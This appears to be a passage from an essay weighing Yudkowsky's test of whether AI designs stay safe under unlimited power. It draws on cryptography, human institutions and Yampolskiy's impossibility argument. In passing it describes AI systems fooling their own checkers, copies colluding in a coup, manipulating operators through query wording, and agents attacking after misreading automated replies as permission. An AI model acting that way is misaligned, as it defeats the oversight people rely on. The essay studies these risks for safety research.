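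Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down chances of power if they are smarter than people and have strange motives. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which he wants people to use for research on making the next generation safe. If people have to rely on such motives in early systems, he thinks they should move quickly to a different arrangement. Yudkowsky meant his test for the more powerful systems, so the two standards conflict mainly over when developers have to switch from one to the other.

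MIRI has published a version of the test that applies to the long term. Taylor (2016), a research agenda for making advanced machine-learning systems safe, says solutions should count as "unsatisfactory in the long term" if they critically depend on a system's ignorance of a discoverable fact, or on its inability to come up with a particular strategy. A developer could accept this and still use such a solution for a few years. The agenda doesn't explain how the developer would know when to stop using it.

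### Limits that people can measure

Designers may be able to rely on some limits even for advanced systems. The commenter on Yudkowsky's page who doubted that large gaps in ability would open unnoticed was relying on such a limit. He expected the AI systems that design new AI systems to notice these gaps, whether between the parts of one system or between many systems in the world. The commenter was apparently Paul Christiano. Archived copies of the discussion omit the names, but another reader refers to "Paul", and Christiano (2015) was commenting elsewhere on Arbital under his own name. The reply to him was apparently from Yudkowsky.

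Besides asking for a detector, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano often seemed convinced that whole classes of problem would take care of themselves, as special cases of some larger problem he expected people to solve. Yudkowsky asked him to name the mechanism that would keep an AI safe when one part had overpowered another. The other reader replied that Christiano had called that situation unlikely, not safe.

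That remark shows where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a large gap opens, and a 50 per cent chance of disaster if it does. The overall risk is 0.5 per cent, and halving either number halves it. Christiano was talking about the first number and Yudkowsky about the second. The second is easier to check, because developers can inspect the mechanism that is supposed to stop the system when a gap opens, while the chance of a gap that has never opened is largely a matter of judgement.

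A reader of Garrabrant's post on robustness to scale thought that developers can often compare the capabilities of two components using more than judgement. He said they can have strong empirical evidence and fairly good theoretical reasons. His own scheme probably needed only the assumption that one more training update does not make a model much better. An update is a small adjustment to the weights, so a version of the model that checks its immediate successor should be nearly as capable as that successor.

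Another reader answered that the trouble comes when the same training produces both sides of an unequal contest, such as proposing plans and finding faults in them, because a model can improve faster at one side than the other. If each update makes it 0.1 per cent better at proposing and 0.05 per cent better at checking, no single update changes much, but after 10,000 updates its skill at proposing has grown about 148 times as much as its skill at checking. The first reader agreed that these unequal contests were the interesting case, and that an assumption as weak as his would rarely be enough for them.

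Measuring the gap between a proposer and its checker also takes two kinds of evidence. To show that the checker can keep up, developers need a lower bound on the checker's ability and an upper bound on the proposer's. Passing hard tests establishes the first. The second is a claim about what the proposer can't do, so it has all the weaknesses of an inability argument. Developers could instead tell the proposer to slip faulty plans past the checker and count how many get through, but the count is informative only if the proposer tries as hard as it can.

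The gap in capability between a system's parts may matter whichever part is stronger. MIRI describes a deliberately crude design in which one part of an agent forms beliefs about the world and another part acts, using those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes too capable relative to the belief-forming part, it may try to fool that part, because a false report of success meets its goal as well as a true one. MIRI thinks a belief-forming part that is too strong could possibly lead to bad outcomes too. A developer who claims to know what gap is small enough may therefore have to give two limits, one for each direction.

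Christiano's position is strongest where people can state a limit precisely, measure how far away it is, and make the system stop when it gets there. A passenger lift, for example, has a maximum load set by the manufacturer, and if too many people step in, it sounds a buzzer and doesn't move. The lift depends on a limit, but nobody gets hurt when a crowd exceeds it. Limits of this kind pass Yudkowsky's test, since he objects only to assumptions that do harm if they are false.

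### What encryption takes for granted

An opponent with unlimited computing power could read most of the world's encrypted messages by trying every key. Keys are commonly 128 bits long, which gives 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possibilities. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Nobody calls this encryption faulty just because an opponent with unlimited power could break it. Banks rely on the limits of an opponent's power, and AI developers may wonder why they can't rely on similar limits.

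One cipher doesn't need the limit. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that the one-time pad keeps a message secret even from an opponent with unlimited computing power. The sender and the recipient share a random key as long as the message, and use it only once. Take a message of one letter, with a key that moves it between 0 and 25 places along the alphabet. If the opponent intercepts a Q, the original could be any of the 26 letters, because each is exactly one shift away and all the shifts are equally likely. For every possible message *m* and every intercepted text *c*,

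P(message is *m*, given *c*) = P(message is *m*).

The opponent learns nothing new from the intercepted text. Trying every key doesn't help him, since it produces every possible message of that length.

The one-time pad is secure but inconvenient, because Shannon also showed that a cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. To send a gigabyte of video, the two sides would first have to exchange a gigabyte of key by another secure route. Nearly everyone prefers to use a short key and assume that the opponent's power is limited, much as most AI developers would probably prefer a useful system that relies on a few assumptions to one that can only halt.

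But even the one-time pad fails a literal omnipotence test, because an omniscient opponent knows the key. Cryptographers don't try to protect against that. They follow a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They don't rely on keeping the design, algorithm or machinery secret, because a spy could steal these and they would be hard to replace. They keep secret only a small key, which they choose at random and can change in a minute.

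AI developers who assume a system doesn't know something can use Kerckhoffs's principle to ask whether it could find out. Taylor's phrase "discoverable fact" draws nearly the same distinction. A capable system could work out that its developers are testing it, or that they edited its goals last month, because both leave evidence, but however clever it is, it can't deduce a random number it has never had access to. A design that relies on the number staying secret is much safer than one that relies on the system not noticing a test, though both fail if the system knows every fact.

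AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes mistook an automated reply for permission to attack. Developers could repair this weakness by having operators sign each approval with a secret key. The system or the software around it could then check the signature and reject a reply from a machine without the key. The signature helps only if the system tries to act only with permission, because otherwise it has no reason to check.

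Cryptography also relies on two kinds of limits, one on an attacker's computing power and one on an attacker's ingenuity. In his Arbital comment, Christiano asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" included a stupid search with enormous computing power or also required efficiency. Physics gives good reason to think that nobody will ever search through 2¹²⁸ keys one by one on an ordinary computer. There is weaker reason to think that nobody will find a clever way to avoid the search, mainly that many people have tried and failed. A limit on an AI's hardware is like the first kind, and a limit on what it could think of is like the second, but without decades of failed attempts to support it.

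Even a sound assumption about an attacker's computing power can become false as computers improve. The Data Encryption Standard, which the United States government adopted in the 1970s, had 2⁵⁶ possible keys, and in 1998 a machine built to search them found a key in less than three days. Cryptographers had expected this because they knew how fast computers were improving and could state in advance how much computation an attack would take, so they had time to design a replacement. To be as confident as cryptographers, AI developers would need an equally exact statement of what their system can't do and a record of outsiders trying to refute it. They would also need a way to recover if the statement turned out to be wrong, as a bank does when it issues new keys.

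### People with limited power

People are another example. Few of them would be safe with unlimited power, and nobody knows how to identify those who would be. Carlsmith observes that people don't share exactly the same values, and that they generally resist death and brainwashing, the human equivalents of being shut down and having one's goals edited. Yet they aren't, at least at present, trying to kill everybody. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, uses the term "human safety problems" for the ways people's values and judgement, like an AI's, may fail in situations far outside their experience.

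Societies use elections, courts and auditors to limit people's power, on the assumption that some of them would do harm if they could. In Arbital's terms, these institutions oppose people instead of directing them. A nurse who would become a tyrant if she were omnipotent may still be an excellent nurse, and a hospital would be wrong to reject her on those grounds. The objection is therefore partly correct, because failing the omnipotence test doesn't show that somebody is dangerous in the job they actually have.

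The hospital can rely on the nurse's limits because they last. She won't become ten times as capable in the next two years, she can't copy herself, and she would need many other people's help to seize any real power. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the plotters are instead 100 copies of one AI model that always decide alike, that chance rises to 95 per cent.

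Real copies don't always decide alike. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident refused to take part, although they mostly ran on the same model as the agents that attacked. Developers might be able to encourage such disagreement by giving the copies different instructions or by using several models with different training. This would create something closer to the check that human plotters face, but the refusals in July didn't stop the attack.

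### If no design can pass

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concludes that nobody can solve the problem of controlling advanced AI. He thinks that people can hope at best for "Safer AI", never entirely safe AI, and he doesn't consider safer AI good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. If he is right, it may seem that no advanced design can pass the omnipotence test.

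Yampolskiy's claim is about the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he chose because the worst case shows the least that a full solution would require. He agrees that people can verify and fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he left most of the cases in between for later work. He also defined the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, but passing the test doesn't require both. A sovereign with exactly the right values would pass even if nobody controlled it, and a system that suspends itself as soon as anything changes would pass without benefiting anyone. So designs could pass even if Yampolskiy were right. His argument challenges the possibility of a system that is superintelligent, useful and certain to stay under control.

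Yampolskiy quotes an opposing view from Yudkowsky, who complained that people declare friendly AI impossible without studying it, although such a claim covers every possible design for a mind and one counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also noted that "impossible" can mean either that somebody has proved a thing impossible from stated assumptions or just that the speaker can't see any way to do it. He admitted that he had always used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy aims for the first, but argues less formally where he can't offer a proof. He replies that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem can be solved. This is a fair answer to optimists, but it doesn't settle whether the problem can be solved.

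If no useful advanced system can pass, that might be a reason to drop the test or a reason not to build the system. A government that requires every dam to survive any conceivable earthquake will get no dams. If the valley below is empty, the rule is silly, because the worst outcome is the loss of a dam. But if a large city lies below, and engineers can't say how strong an earthquake to expect, the fact that no design satisfies the rule is a good reason not to build. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI is like the dam above the city. Failing the test matters little for a system that drafts letters, because people can correct its mistakes.

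The answer also depends on what happens if careful developers stop. The test separates designs that pass from those that fail, but it doesn't rank the failures. A pass or fail result is enough when everyone is willing to wait. When somebody is going to build a system regardless, the choice is among designs that all fail, and one with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is much better than one with a 50 per cent chance. Yampolskiy says there is no such thing as partial safety where existential risks are concerned. That may be a good reason to refuse both designs, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose one.

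### Suspending as a way out

Yudkowsky argues that the test is not too strict, because a system can pass by suspending itself to disk. This answers much of the objection that no design can pass, since stopping is far easier than ruling the world wisely.

Nobody has designed a detector that recognises every kind of gain. Even with a perfect one, once the system is on the disk, its operators have to decide whether to start it again with its new abilities. If the gain came from a stray network cable, they can unplug the cable and continue. If the system learned something, they can't easily remove the gain, so they have to either leave the system switched off for good or judge whether it is safe with abilities they have never seen it use.

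The operators will decide under pressure whether to restart the system. Suppose the detector gives a false alarm once a week, and a dangerous gain happens once in ten years. By the time it does, the operators will have restarted the system safely about 520 times, and they will probably restart it again. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff decided that a warning about their agents didn't require them to stop an evaluation, even though they were far less used to ignoring alarms.

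How the system stops matters too. Yudkowsky also mentions that it might pause for "a safe user query", but making the query safe is difficult. A system that knew everything would know how its operators would respond to every possible wording of the question, so it could determine their answer by choosing the wording. Suspending without a message avoids this, but the operators then learn nothing about what happened. As a compromise, the developers could write a fixed message in advance that reports only that the system has stopped.

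Suspension therefore works well for short-lived or reversible gains in power, such as an unexpected connection. For a lasting gain, it gives people time, which is valuable if they can use it to find out what the system would do and if no competitor is running a similar system without the detector.

### Three uses of the test

How serious these objections are depends on what developers do with a design that fails the test. They could refuse to build it, use the failure to find faults, or ask how far the system is from becoming dangerous.

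Suppose a company wants an AI agent to repair software on its customers' computers. The agent has no administrator passwords, and the company believes it couldn't break into the administrator accounts. The design still fails the test, because the company's engineers don't know what the agent would do with those accounts.

If a design must pass the test before it can be built, the company has to stop until it has an agent that would leave the accounts alone even if it had the passwords. Yudkowsky seems to have intended the test to be used this way. He calls predicted misuse of unlimited power a bug, which alone might suggest something to fix in the next version, but he also says that not knowing how to use such power safely is "no excuse for building an omni-unsafe system". Used this way, the test excludes nearly every existing practical system, including many that have never hurt anyone.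 Excluding them is easiest to justify where a single failure would be irreversible and nobody can measure the system's capabilities.

A company that uses the test to find bugs would keep working. Its engineers would note that the agent's safety depends on it not getting into the accounts, then leave working passwords where it can find them in a practice environment and see what it does. If it uses them, the engineers have found a fault they would have missed by looking only at failed break-ins. If it doesn't, they have a little evidence about its habits, though it may have recognised the practice environment. They can also make the passwords expire every hour, so that a stolen one soon stops working.

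Several readers of Garrabrant's post said they used his idea in this way. One, who designs oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), said his designs would stay safe at any scale as long as the oracle couldn't get out of its box, and would fail if it could. He found this useful because it showed him where to look for problems. Another worried that people would throw away bright but flawed ideas after finding that they didn't scale, when others could have repaired them. He wanted people to publish such ideas and list the ways they fail. Requiring a design to pass the test before anyone builds it encourages that waste. Using the test to find bugs produces the list, but developers can record a fault and never fix it.

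The third use is to estimate how far the agent is from being dangerous. Suppose the agent can reliably do jobs that take a skilled person up to 4 hours, and breaking into the accounts would take a skilled intruder about 40 hours. The company then has a tenfold margin. If the agent's ability doubles every six months, the margin will last about 20 months, since a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings. If the tests have understated the agent's ability by a factor of three, it will last only about 10 months. Customers and regulators can understand a figure like this and ask what the company plans to do when the margin is gone.

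A tenfold margin is less reliable than it looks. Even a small chance of breaking in adds up over many attempts. The margin can also vary by ability, so a system with a tenfold margin in hacking may have none in persuading a customer to read out a password. The estimated difficulty of the break-in may be wrong, as AISI's estimate was for its Zero Energy network. One of Garrabrant's readers warned more generally that properties of complex systems which look independent of scale usually hold only across a few orders of magnitude.

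Developers also can't learn a system's goals from its margin. Two agents with the same tenfold margin may behave very differently once it is gone, if one would leave the accounts alone and the other would break into them as soon as it could. Developers who use margins still need the second use of the test to tell these agents apart. It makes sense to start testing while the margin is large, because a mistake in the practice environment is still harmless then.

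Garrabrant allowed for something like this combination. He was very worried about plans that aren't robust to scale, partly because he thought AI was still early on an S-shaped curve of progress and its abilities could soon rise steeply. But he also thought people may have to depend on systems that aren't very robust, and "be careful not to push them too far". They might even decide to build an AGI that isn't robust at all, and he asked that they at least realise they were doing so. For the company with the repair agent, being careful would mean stating the level of ability at which its safety argument fails, measuring the agent against that level after every update, and deciding in advance who will switch the agent off when it gets close.
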